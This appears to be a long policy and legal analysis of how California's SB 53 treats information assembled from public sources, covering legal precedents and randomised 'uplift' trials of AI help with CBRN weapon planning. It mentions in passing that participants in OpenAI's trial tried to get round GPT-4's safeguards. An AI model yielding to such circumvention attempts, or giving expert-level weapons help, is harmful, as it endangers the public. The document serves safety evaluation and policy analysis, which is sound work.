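| Kind of answer | What the chatbot does | Separate-facts reading | Whole-answer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim retrieval | Repeats a page of the clock's manual | Similar | Similar |
| Translation | Puts a German manual into English | Similar | Usually similar |
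| Plain-language explanation | Rewrites a specialist article for a beginner | Similar, except for any added steps | Depends on what it adds |
| Summary of one source | Cuts a 300-page manual to two pages | Similar | Usually similar |
| Collection from many sources | Combines six articles into one plan | Similar | Different, unless the combining is clerical |
| Reconciliation | Decides which of two conflicting articles is right | The verdict needs its own source | Different |
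| Filling a gap by inference | Works out the missing pendulum's length | The result needs its own source, unless the inference is routine | Different, unless the inference is routine |
| Advice fitted to one user | Diagnoses the fault from photographs | Different | Different |

**Verbatim retrieval** is easy even if the chatbot finds the right page among 300, because the manual's index would do the same.

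Translation changes the language of information but not its selection, order or completeness. People who read German already have the information in nearly the form the chatbot gives, and a human translator could make up the difference without knowing anything about clocks. The case is harder if the original is in a private shorthand that only three historians can read. Turning that into English is closer to solving a puzzle, and someone who had the original would need an expert to read it.

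**A plain-language explanation** may only define terms, as a glossary does. Suppose an article for clockmakers tells the reader to put the clock "in beat." If the chatbot explains that this means making the ticks evenly spaced, the form has barely changed. But the chatbot may also explain how to listen for uneven ticks, which part to bend, and how far. The article omits those steps because every clockmaker knows them. If a beginner's book supplies them, the answer is a collection from two sources. If no book does, the chatbot has added facts that are not public in any form. An evaluator should therefore compare the explanation with the article line by line and mark everything the article assumes but does not state.

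A summary normally contains less than its source, which favours the developer on either reading. The exception is a summary whose value lies in what it omits. Suppose the manual covers twelve models of clock and forty repairs, and warns that the wrong repair will jam the mechanism. A chatbot summarises only the two pages a beginner needs. This saves the beginner only some reading if the contents page would have led to the same pages. But if choosing them takes a clockmaker's knowledge, the chatbot has done the expert part of the job.

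The readings differ on collection. On the separate-facts reading, the plan built from six articles is public unless someone counts its order as a separate fact. On the whole-answer reading, the result depends on how hard it is to select and arrange the six articles. Listing six shops that sell clock oil is only clerical work, but the repair plan takes more than that if a beginner with all 200 articles would not know which six mattered. The developer can still succeed by finding a public equivalent, such as a book chapter that brings the steps together in a different style, because a substantially similar form need not be identical.

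**Reconciliation** adds a judgement. Suppose one article gives the clock's driving weight as 60 kilograms and another gives it as 90, and the chatbot explains that 60 is right for this clock because the other article describes a later model. Both figures are public, but the judgement about which one is right is a further claim, and the user needs it. That claim is public only if somebody has published a correction or a review that settles the point. If the chatbot only reports that the articles disagree, it has made a small collection and left the decision to the user.

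**An inference** can be routine or expert. Nobody has published the length of the missing pendulum, but a catalogue lists the number of teeth on each wheel, and these show that the pendulum made 1,440 complete swings an hour. One swing therefore took 3,600 ÷ 1,440 = 2.5 seconds. The school formula for a simple pendulum, with *g* for the acceleration due to gravity and *T* for the time of one swing, then gives its length:

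*L* = *g*(*T*/2π)² = 9.81 × (2.5/2π)² ≈ 1.55 metres

A developer can fairly argue that this length was already accessible, since the formula and the tooth counts are public and a physics student could calculate it from them. The argument is weaker if the student would not have known that tooth counts reveal the length. It fails if the missing figure is how much wear the old wheels can tolerate, which only an experienced clockmaker could estimate. One commenter on SB 1047 wanted the exclusion to cover anything a human expert could obtain, but SB 53 does not include that language.

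California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022) that the state's consumer privacy law gives consumers a right to know the inferences a business generates about them. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022), these include inferences based on publicly available data. The privacy law has a different purpose from SB 53, but the opinion is a reason to list an inference separately from the facts behind it.

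**Advice fitted to one user** is another easy case. No public source describes the damage in this user's photographs, just as none described the beginner's backwards wheel, so the exclusion does not cover the diagnosis on either reading.

### The 2024 memo on expert synthesis

In the August 2024 memo that explained SB 1047's "ordinary person", Calvin gave the "expert synthesis of obscure virology papers" as an example of what the bill's exclusion would not cover. The exclusion was meant to cover the example in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, where instructions for a weapon are already assembled and anyone can find them with a search engine.

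That reasoning does not carry over directly to SB 53, which does not refer to an ordinary person. The words "substantially similar form" can lead to the same result on the whole-answer reading, but not on the separate-facts reading, under which the exclusion would cover the synthesis if each of its facts were in a paper.

Even on the whole-answer reading, the two laws treat some cases differently. The table compares SB 1047, as the memo explains it, with SB 53.

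| What is public | What the chatbot gives | SB 1047's exclusion | SB 53's exclusion, whole-answer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beginner's repair guide | The same guide | Applies | Applies |
| Scattered specialist articles | A plan for beginners | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| One specialist article that already contains the full plan | The same plan, still in specialist language | Does not apply | Applies |
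| Simple facts scattered through forty years of magazines | One complete plan | May apply, if an ordinary person could reasonably find them all | Does not apply, unless the combining is clerical |

SB 53 is more lenient toward developers than SB 1047 when an expert has already published the synthesis for other experts, but stricter when the separate facts are simple and the difficulty lies in combining them. Developers and critics therefore cannot safely reuse an analysis prepared for SB 1047.

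The memo is weak evidence of what SB 53 means because it is about a vetoed bill, and the Assembly committee does not list Calvin's organisation among SB 53's sponsors. But it shows that an advocate involved with the earlier bill saw synthesis as a problem a year before the Legislature chose the word "form".

### Whether a model should be treated differently from a teacher

If a model's clear explanation of public science can count as a risk, one may ask why a human teacher's does not. Commenters argued about this under *My takes on SB-1047* (leogao, 2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong that supported SB 1047 and treated public information as outside the bill. One commenter pointed out that the final text exempted only information reasonably accessible to an ordinary person, so a developer might be liable for explaining public material unusually well.

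A supporter of the bill accepted this as sensible. If jargon had kept ordinary people from using some piece of weapons science, a model that translated the jargon might have contributed to the harm. The next question would be whether the harm would have happened anyway, for example because the attacker could have cheaply hired an unscrupulous expert.

The critic replied with two cases. In the first, a brilliant teacher makes videos that explain bioengineering as clearly as the best popular channels explain mathematics. Students love them, new companies form, and one viewer uses what he learned to kill people. Free-speech norms protect the teacher. In the second, a language model explains the same science just as well, with the same benefits and one user who kills people, but its developer is liable. The critic saw no reason for the difference in treatment, and compared it to tolerating deaths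 from coal pollution while holding nuclear plants to extreme safety standards.

Another commenter gave several answers. The first was that the test in SB 1047 was what ordinary people could access, not what they already knew. Smaller models outside the bill, the commenter argued, already made nearly all published knowledge accessible, so a large model would have to do something close to original intellectual work before its developer was at risk. This answer doesn't work under SB 53, because small foundation models don't count as sources.

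The commenter's second answer was that a chatbot is more like a private tutor than someone who posts videos. If the teacher had coached one student through designing a weapon and then planning its release, investigators would reasonably ask whether the teacher was an accomplice. The commenter also doubted that any layperson had ever carried out a large attack of this kind without experts helping with the hard parts, even though videos and textbooks had long been available. This is only the commenter's impression, but it bears on form because it suggests that fixed explanations still leave a beginner with a good deal of expert work to do. The commenter did not think that a model's benefits to other users should excuse its part in a massacre, since nobody excuses people on that ground.

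A commenter on another post, *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, preferred to compare a model with an employee, arguing that the police would probably investigate an agency that advertised brilliant workers who would do anything, including help with crimes. The comparison fits AI agents that carry out tasks better than it fits a chatbot that explains how pendulums work.

The critic's objection is much weaker under SB 53, which is a disclosure law and does not make a developer liable for a murder merely because its model gave a good explanation. The teacher's videos are also public sources. If a model gives the same lesson in writing, the developer can cite the video, and the change from speech to text is clerical. The model and the teacher are then treated alike for anything the teacher has taught in public. They are treated differently when the model gives a lesson that no teacher has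 published, or tutors someone through a particular problem, because no public equivalent exists.

A rule like this still implies, as a participant in the first exchange remarked, that people should publish useful but dangerous science so clearly that anyone could understand it. A clear new textbook would reduce the risk that a developer has to report without making the world safer, and might make it less safe. Any exclusion for public information has this effect, but the whole-answer reading limits it, because the textbook would have to contain something close to the model's answer, not just the facts behind it.

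### Questions that separate easy cases from hard ones

An evaluator who has the model's answer and the public sources side by side can sort most cases with five questions.

1. **Does one public source already give substantially the whole answer, at about the same level of difficulty?** If so, the form is similar on either reading, and differences of wording, language or medium will rarely matter.
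2. **Does the answer contain a verdict, calculation or diagnosis that no public source contains?** If so, the exclusion does not cover that part on either reading, unless a non-specialist with the sources could have supplied it by routine work.
3. **Who chose the facts?** If the user named the six articles and asked for their contents, the user did the selecting and the chatbot only fetched them. If the user asked how to restart the clock, the selection was the chatbot's.
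4. **What would a beginner with all the sources on the desk still have to do?** Copying, sorting by date and looking up words are clerical. Knowing which article to trust, which step comes first or what the author left out is not.
5. **Does the result change if the evaluator considers the whole conversation?** Six replies that each match one article may add up to the plan, and a developer should not get a different result because the user asked for it one step at a time.

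Cases are hard when every claim is public, no single source combines them, and specialists disagree about how much skill it took to combine them. Whether the exclusion applies can then depend on which of the two readings is used. A developer should apply both and, if the results differ, treat the risk as one it still has to assess.

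## How older law treats information assembled from public sources

Long before SB 53, American judges and officials had to choose between something like the separate-facts and whole-answer readings in disputes about espionage, nuclear secrecy, trade secrets and bomb-making instructions. They reached different results. None of the laws involved required a company to assess or disclose a risk, so these decisions can inform a court reading SB 53 but do not bind it.

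### Heine's reports on the aircraft industry

Heine, a German-born American who had worked for Ford and Chrysler, returned to the United States in May 1940. Volkswagen had asked him to find out what he could about the American car and aircraft industries. He read magazines, newspapers, handbooks and trade catalogues, wrote to aircraft manufacturers, talked to one or two factory employees and visited the World's Fair in New York. He condensed what he found into reports on which aircraft the country was making, how many, where and with how many workers. He mailed the reports to addresses in New York and Peru for others to forward to Germany.

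In *United States v. Heine* (1945), Judge Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, reversed a jury's conviction of Heine for conspiring to break an espionage law. The law carried up to 20 years in prison and covered sending abroad "information relating to the national defense" with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation. Hand reasoned that the armed services decide what to keep secret, and they had never tried to withhold the facts at issue. If anyone could lawfully publish those facts at home, sending them abroad could not be a crime. The law covered the substance of the information, not the work of making it easier to use, so it made no difference that Heine had "combed it out, arranged it and compressed it into convenient form".

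Hand's decision in United States v. Heine is the best precedent for a developer whose model has combined six scattered articles into one plan. It also helps a developer whose sources are hard to find, because Hand was satisfied that anyone "willing to take the pains" could lawfully have gathered the material, and he set no limit on the effort required. But some of Heine's sources might not qualify under SB 53, because a manufacturer's private letter or a conversation with a factory worker is lawful to obtain but not clearly accessible to the public.

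The decision in *Heine* depends heavily on the military's consent. In *United States v. Rosenberg*, a later espionage appeal, the Second Circuit described its decision in *Heine* as covering information that the armed forces "had consented to have made public". Their silence was evidence of consent because they could have asked manufacturers to keep quiet. Nobody has a comparable role for most published science, so an article's presence in a library doesn't show that an official considered it safe.

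Hand also read the law narrowly to avoid absurd results, such as an American going to prison for sending a railway map to someone in Britain. Relying only on open sources did not clear Heine of the other charge, conspiring to act as an unregistered foreign agent. Hand upheld that conviction because the jury could infer that the reports were really for the German government.

### The hydrogen bomb article

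In February 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* asked the US Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of a draft article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The department replied that parts of the draft were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. When the magazine refused, the government sued to stop publication.

The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same material in public sources. The government replied that the core of the article had never appeared in print. It also claimed that it could censor even public information if the information became dangerous enough when "drawn together, synthesized and collated".

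In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full trial. He found that the article contained important concepts that were not public. Other parts had appeared in scattered sources, but he thought the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in print. He gave weight to the writer's skill in recognising what was relevant, asking the right questions and guessing correctly. He compared this to the work of the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which very few of the magazine's readers could have done.

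Warren was concerned that the article could save a medium-sized country time by steering it away from dead ends, though he did not think it would let anyone build a bomb at home. He was making a comparative judgement about how much the article added for a particular kind of reader.

He concluded that not all the data was publicly available "in the same fashion, if it is available at all". The phrase "in the same fashion" comes close to SB 53's "substantially similar form", but the ruling has limited value as a precedent on synthesis. Because he had found that some concepts were not public in any form, he did not have to decide whether the government could restrict an arrangement of wholly public facts. The *Reporters Committee* decision, on scattered criminal records, is better authority for the idea that a compilation can differ from its parts, although it concerned privacy.

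Unlike SB 53, the Atomic Energy Act has no exclusion for facts that are already public. Its definition of restricted data covers "all data" about the design of atomic weapons unless the government has removed the data from that category. Prior publication could therefore count only as evidence about how much harm the article would do.

No appeals court reviewed Warren's reasoning. The government dropped the case in September 1979 after a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine published the article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, regards Warren's opinion as still a precedent for classification decisions. The precedent is weak, because a trial judge's temporary order does not bind other courts. As with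 the printable gun files in *Defense Distributed*, circumstances changed before anyone settled the main question.

### Classifying a compilation of unclassified items

Under section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), on national security information, federal officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the normal standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. The order was still current in August 2026, when *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a post from the director of ISOO, the office that oversees classification, described it as defining the rules.

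Suppose a town keeps one list of the days its clock tower's caretaker is off and another of the days builders leave the tower door unlocked. A sheet that combines them shows when the tower is both open and unguarded, which neither list shows alone. But merging two lists of shops that sell clock oil is convenient without revealing any new relationship between the shops.

*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on classification practice, begins by noting that it might seem obvious that nobody should classify compilations of unclassified items. One objection to classifying them is that if a combination reveals a secret, at least one of the items was sensitive, and officials should have classified that item in the first place. A government can act on this objection when it controls the items. The objection doesn't help under SB 53, because neither the state nor a developer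 can make a journal article secret after a library has bought it.

The rule covers only information that the federal government owns, controls or has had produced, so officials could not use it to classify a chatbot's summary of ordinary trade journals. Under the order, officials also must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need. SB 53 has no similar instruction to treat information as public in cases of doubt.

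### Trade secrets made from known elements

Trade-secret law protects valuable business information against people who take it improperly or betray a confidence. In *Imperial Chemical Industries v. National Distillers* (1965), a federal appeals court held that a combination of features that are each in the public domain can be a trade secret if the combination is secret and gives its owner a competitive advantage.

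California's courts follow the same principle. In *Altavion v. Konica Minolta* (2014), a small company had confidentially shown a subsidiary of a large one its design for barcodes that could reveal whether someone had altered a printed document. The subsidiary argued that the elements of the design were already known. The state's Court of Appeal held that the combination could be a trade secret even if some or all of its elements were public.

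These rulings support the whole-answer reading, since they show that California law can treat a combination as non-public when its parts are public. But the state's trade-secret statute protects information whose value comes from not being "generally known", whereas SB 53's exclusion depends on whether information is accessible. A thesis on a library shelf, for example, may be accessible to everyone even if almost nobody knows what it contains.

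Trade-secret law also protects a combination only against certain people. If a clockmaker assembles a private repair manual from public articles, an apprentice who steals it breaks the law, but a competitor who independently writes the same manual from those articles does not. A court can therefore protect the manual without finding that the public could not have produced it.

### The federal ban on teaching weapon-making

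A federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), prohibits teaching someone to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about how to do so. It applies only if the person intends the information to further a federal crime of violence, or knows that a particular recipient intends to use it that way. The law has no exception for information that is already public.

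Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed the ban in June 1995, less than two months after the Oklahoma City bombing. The Senate approved it, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a requirement for a study. The resulting study, the Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997), concluded that anyone could easily get detailed instructions for making bombs from reference books, underground publishers and the internet. A quick search of the Library of Congress alone found at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject.

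The department still supported Feinstein's proposed ban, with some changes. Congress enacted the ban in 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) attributes the delay partly to free-speech concerns, which the department's report helped overcome.

The Department of Justice could take both positions because it distinguished publishing information to the general public from helping a criminal. The First Amendment normally prevents the government from punishing people for publishing true, lawfully obtained information, even if some reader will foreseeably misuse it. The case for punishment is even weaker when the same information is available elsewhere, because silencing one publisher achieves little. For this point, the department relied on *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a Supreme Court decision about a newspaper that had printed a crime victim's name.

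Knowingly helping a particular person commit a crime is different, because the law punishes the help rather than the words used to give it. In the report's example, someone teaches another person in October how to cheat on a tax return due in April. The teacher can be guilty of aiding tax fraud. It would hardly be a defence that the tax rules and forms were in every public library.

### Arthur's conviction and the dissent

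Few courts have considered the part of section 842(p) that requires only knowledge. One case involved Christopher Arthur, whose business sold manuals and training for resisting a tyrannical government. An FBI informant told Arthur that federal agents would probably return to the informant's house and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent about three hours teaching him how to fortify the house, including with explosives. A jury convicted Arthur, and the trial judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for this and several weapons offences.

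The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld the law by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur*, Agee (2025) reasoned that such teaching is an integral part of the intended crime, because without it the other person would lack the means to commit the crime. He also stressed that, under the knowledge requirement, someone who sends a book to ten people and later learns that one of them plans violence has not broken this part of the law, because the sender did not know of the plan when he sent the book.

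Judge Gregory dissented, partly because the law restricts "publicly available and socially valuable information". He quoted the Department of Justice's finding that instructions were easy to get, and argued that such a law burdens the speaker without keeping the information from the listener.

This is a fair challenge to the majority's causal argument. Someone who could and would have read the same instructions in a library does not lack the means, so the lesson might have made no difference under an ordinary but-for test. But the prosecution does not have to show that the lesson made a difference. The offence depends on what the teacher taught and what he knew about the recipient. Arthur's conduct is also a poor test of the dissent's point, because he had told the informant that he kept some of his material off the internet. His appeal did not depend on that fact, because he challenged the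 law as a whole and did not claim that the Constitution protected his own lessons.

### How a court could use these authorities

| Authority | What a party could take from it | Main difference from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| *Heine* | Developer: arranging public facts does not change their substance | A criminal law that did not mention form |
| *Progressive* | State: an expert account can go well beyond scattered sources | No exclusion for public information, and some concepts were not public |
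| Executive Order 13526 | State: a compilation can reveal something its items do not | Covers only federal government information |
| Combination trade secrets | State: a combination can be non-public when its parts are public | Depends on what is generally known and on improper conduct |
| Section 842(p) | State: public availability does not excuse knowing help with a crime | Requires criminal intent or knowledge |

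The table favours the state, but the differences in wording matter more than the number of authorities on each side. Hand could dismiss Heine's arranging and condensing because the law he was interpreting covered "information" and did not mention form, whereas SB 53 does. A developer can rely on *Heine* for the meaning of "information", but that leaves open what "substantially similar form" would add if arrangement never counted.

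Developers have a better argument from how the other laws are drafted. The executive order and California's trade-secret statute both expressly mention compilations, and SB 53 does not. The Legislature could have copied that language if it had wanted compilations of public facts to fall outside the exclusion. The state can reply that the executive order needed a special rule because officials otherwise classify information item by item, while SB 53's requirement of a similar form already calls for comparing more than the individual items. That reply is persuasive up to a point, but a court that wanted a clear statement from the Legislature could reasonably reject it.

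The distinction between clerical and specialist work would let a court avoid choosing between *Heine* and *Progressive*. A patient, careful clerk could have compiled most of Heine's reports. In Warren's view, Morland's article required someone who could tell which facts mattered and work out what was missing. But the distinction does not fit Hand's reasoning, which would have protected the reports even if an aircraft engineer had written them.

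Evaluators can borrow a test from the executive order. Anyone who claims that a model's answer differs from its public sources should be able to name the additional relationship the answer reveals. For the tower clock, this might be which six of the 200 articles matter and in what order to follow them. If the evaluator cannot name one, the answer is probably just a convenient collection. But the order's test is narrower than SB 53's wording, because a plain-language explanation can change the form of information without revealing any new relationship.

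Section 842(p) supports the distinction between information and assistance, because Congress knew that instructions were widely available and still punished people who knowingly supplied them to someone planning violence. The section is less helpful for deciding when a chatbot's reply amounts to assistance. The offence depends on the teacher's state of mind, and SB 53's definition has no such element, so a developer may have to count help that its model gave to a user whose purpose nobody could have guessed.

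The free-speech argument is also weaker for SB 53 than in the older cases. Hand and the Department of Justice were both considering laws that could send people to prison for sharing facts, which was a good reason to exempt public information. A narrow reading of SB 53's exclusion would not make anyone withdraw a book or stop a chatbot from answering. The developer could still object that the state is forcing it to speak, but that is a separate First Amendment question that none of these authorities addresses. The older concern could apply again if California adopted the mandatory standards that the Governor has proposed.

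## Comparing people with and without the model

Developers use controlled trials to test whether a model changes what people manage to do. A search log can't show this, though it can show that the facts in a model's answer are public. In a trial, researchers recruit similar people, give them the same task, and randomly choose who may use the model. The others, the control group, have only the permitted tools. If the groups are large enough, random assignment should spread talent and experience about evenly between them, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the model.

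People often call these trials "uplift studies". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using this as a main term because the term does not specify the study's design, the quantity it estimates or the direction of the effect. The direction matters because "uplift" implies a gain, but a chatbot that confidently gives beginners a wrong instruction can leave them worse off than a search engine would.

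### A trial with invented numbers

Suppose the chocolate factory wants to know whether a new chatbot helps beginners temper chocolate. It recruits 100 people who have never tried it and gives each a kitchen and an afternoon to make one glossy bar. Fifty can use only a search engine, and the other 50 can also use the chatbot. Ten people in the search-only group succeed (20%), compared with 15 in the chatbot group (30%), so the gain is 10 percentage points.

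Luck could easily produce a difference of that size. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two proportions, with *p* for each group's success rate and *n* for its size, is

gain ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

= 0.10 ± 1.96 × √[(0.3 × 0.7)/50 + (0.2 × 0.8)/50] ≈ 0.10 ± 0.17

The interval runs from about −7 to +27 points, so the result is consistent with a chatbot that slightly lowers the success rate or one that more than doubles it. The factory could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift", but that would not show that there was no uplift. The factory would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 20% to 30%.

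Now suppose the controls may also use an older open-weight model, and 14 of the 50 succeed. The gain falls to 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about −16 to +20, even though the new chatbot hasn't changed. Detecting a real difference that small would take about 8,000 people in each group. A developer that gives its controls a fairly good older model will therefore rarely find a statistically significant gain in a trial of ordinary size.

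The search-only group suits SB 53's public-information exclusion, while the open-weight model group is relevant only to the "materially contribute" requirement. A developer with enough participants can run all three groups.

### What the control group may use

The control group's tools are the trial's baseline, so they need as much care as the choice of model. One of the most detailed public specifications comes from a laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* sets out what its controls could use:

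| Resource | Access |
|---|---|
| Search engines, ordinary websites and videos | Yes |
| Research databases, online courses and textbooks | Yes |
| Forums, question-and-answer sites and social media | Read only |
| Chat rooms, messaging and email | No |
| Chatbots and AI summaries in search results | No |

The read-only rule suits SB 53 well because an old forum post is public information, while a specialist's reply to a participant's new question is private help. The list of sources is less suitable for paid material, since the databases and textbooks it describes are free. A developer that wants to count paywalled articles as public should give its control group a budget to buy them. Otherwise it may credit the model with information that the control group could have bought.

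Other definitions leave more room for disagreement. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains over open documents, search engines and "commodity software already available". An open-weight chatbot is arguably commodity software, so two teams following this definition could disagree about whether to give one to the control group.

Anthropic justifies an internet baseline by calling the internet "the most easily accessible alternative" to a model. That was a good reason when few people used chatbots. But a free chatbot is now about as easy to reach as a search engine, so the same reasoning could support letting the control group use a competitor's model, which would not fit SB 53's exclusion.

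### The main trials

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes one of the first large trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), reports a much larger trial for Amazon and summarises an earlier exercise by RAND, an American research organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) outlines one of Anthropic's trials. The table lists these alongside Active Site's trial and the written-task study by Zhang and colleagues.

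| Trial | Control group's tools | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Internet without AI | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Written research questions | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; not significant |
| RAND, 2024 | Internet | 15 teams | Written plan | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Basic internet resources | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plan, up to two days | Scores 2.53 times the controls' with Claude Opus 4, and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 |
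| Active Site, 2025 | Internet with AI blocked | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Internet without AI | 57 novices | Hard written and coding problems | About 17% correct with AI, 5% without |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | A traditional search engine | 527 non-experts | Written plan | Material gain in one of four weapon categories |

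Experts appeared to gain more than students in OpenAI's trial, but the two groups used different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that rarely refused, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The experts may have gained more because they knew more biology or because their model refused less often, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

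OpenAI also made many comparisons, which raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, so it applied a stricter test to each. If it had tested only total accuracy, without that correction, the difference would have been significant. The company pointed out that such statistical rules are meant to prevent false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a real danger may do far more harm.

RAND randomly assigned teams to plan with the internet alone or with a language model as well. The difference between the two groups had a *p*-value of 0.64, meaning that a difference at least as large would appear 64% of the time if the model had no effect. With 15 teams, the exercise could have detected only a very large effect. The models also dated from the summer of 2023, so neither 2024 trial is much evidence about a model released today.

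### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Participants in Anthropic's trial, who came from two contracting firms, drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude had a version without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The ratios in the table come from Gupta and colleagues. They are imprecise because two or three unusually able people can move the average substantially in groups this small. Anthropic still treated the result as a reason for caution, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a factor in the stricter protections the company applied to Opus 4.

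Anthropic's April 2026 system card for the Claude Mythos Preview model covers two more uplift trials with people, one on virology procedures and the other on a catastrophic biological scenario (Anthropic). In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1 and urged the company to expand its evaluations involving people.

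The UK AI Security Institute has used more than one kind of comparison. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures, which tests the quality of the help rather than how much better people do with the model than without it.

The institute also commissioned a randomised trial in cybersecurity, described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The trial aimed to learn how AI affects attackers below expert level, and 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. A developer could use the same design but shouldn't assume the result applies to weapons, because the Amazon trial found that effects differed between fields even within CBRN.

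### Active Site's laboratory trial

Most trials end with a written answer, but a good plan on paper may fail in a laboratory. Active Site instead had novices do physical laboratory work over 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks covered basic skills such as measuring small volumes of liquid and growing cells. Staff gave safety training but no laboratory instruction, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

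Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The trial was designed to detect a rise in the completion rate from about 19% to 40%, but so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

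The secondary results weakly suggest that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, though leaving out absentees weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

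Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without it to finish the core tasks. They overestimated both how many novices would finish and how much difference AI would make.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger gain with models from roughly the same period, so the type of task probably explains much of the contrast. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests that gains may be greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It repeats the study's claim that novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate", but their accuracy was 17% with AI and 5% without it, a ratio of about 3.4. The 4.16 is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), so reading it as a ratio of success rates exaggerates the difference.

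### Expert-level help without a material gain

The Amazon trial covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Its participants had some relevant education but no completed degree in the field. One group wrote a plan with the model and another without it. A third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

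Gupta and colleagues called a gain material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, retested the model, and reported that it no longer exceeded the threshold. A rule this strict reduces false alarms but can miss real gains, so the other three results do not show that the model added nothing.

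The trial also shows that the absolute and comparative standards can give different results. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, yet the chemical plans showed no material gain over search. If "expert-level assistance" in SB 53 describes the quality of the help, the model may have met that condition in many of the chemical weapons cases. If it describes how well the user performs, a developer would need other evidence, because the trial compared users' plans with those of other non-experts.

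### How AI reaches the control group

Participants may get AI help from summaries in search results, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that they may also consult a chatbot after hours. In a drug trial, by contrast, patients in the control group usually can't buy the new drug themselves.

Researchers have tried several ways to keep control groups from using AI. OpenAI told controls that any use of generative AI, including AI features in search engines, would disqualify them, and a supervisor watched the experts' screens. Active Site blocked AI summaries and chatbot sites on its network and on the laptops it lent out. It also banned study at home, but could not block participants' own phones there.

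When Active Site's trial ended, four of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI occasionally, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. If that is accurate, the control group used AI in at most about 1.3% of its sessions (4/76 × 25%). Excluding those four people did not change the conclusions. People may underreport breaking a rule, so an evaluator should treat the reported use as a minimum.

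Hidden use makes a model look less helpful than it is. If a share *h* of the controls secretly use the model and do as well as the people who have it openly, then on average

measured gain = true gain × (1 − *h*)

If ten of the 50 people in the chocolate factory's search-only group secretly ask the chatbot, *h* is 0.2 and a true gain of 10 points appears as 8. This reduction matters more in a small trial, which may already have too few participants to detect the full 10 points.

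AI-written web pages are harder to exclude because no firewall can recognise them all. Limiting searches to pages from before 2020 would remove nearly all of them, but it would also remove newer human writing that SB 53 counts as public. Saving the pages that control participants open is more practical, since an evaluator can then check whether a participant who succeeded relied on text that a model probably wrote.

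### Other ways to distort the comparison

Giving people more time with the model can exaggerate the gain from it. In the Amazon trial, people who revised their plans with the model had a second day to think, and no group revised its plans with search alone. Part of any improvement may come from the extra day. Requiring a gain in new plans as well reduces this bias, but a group that spent a second day revising its plans with search alone would have removed it.

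Giving both groups the same amount of time can still favour one of them. Active Site's participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier than the controls, so a shorter trial might have shown a wider gap. A trial with a tight deadline measures speed as well as ability, and a patient attacker may not have a deadline.

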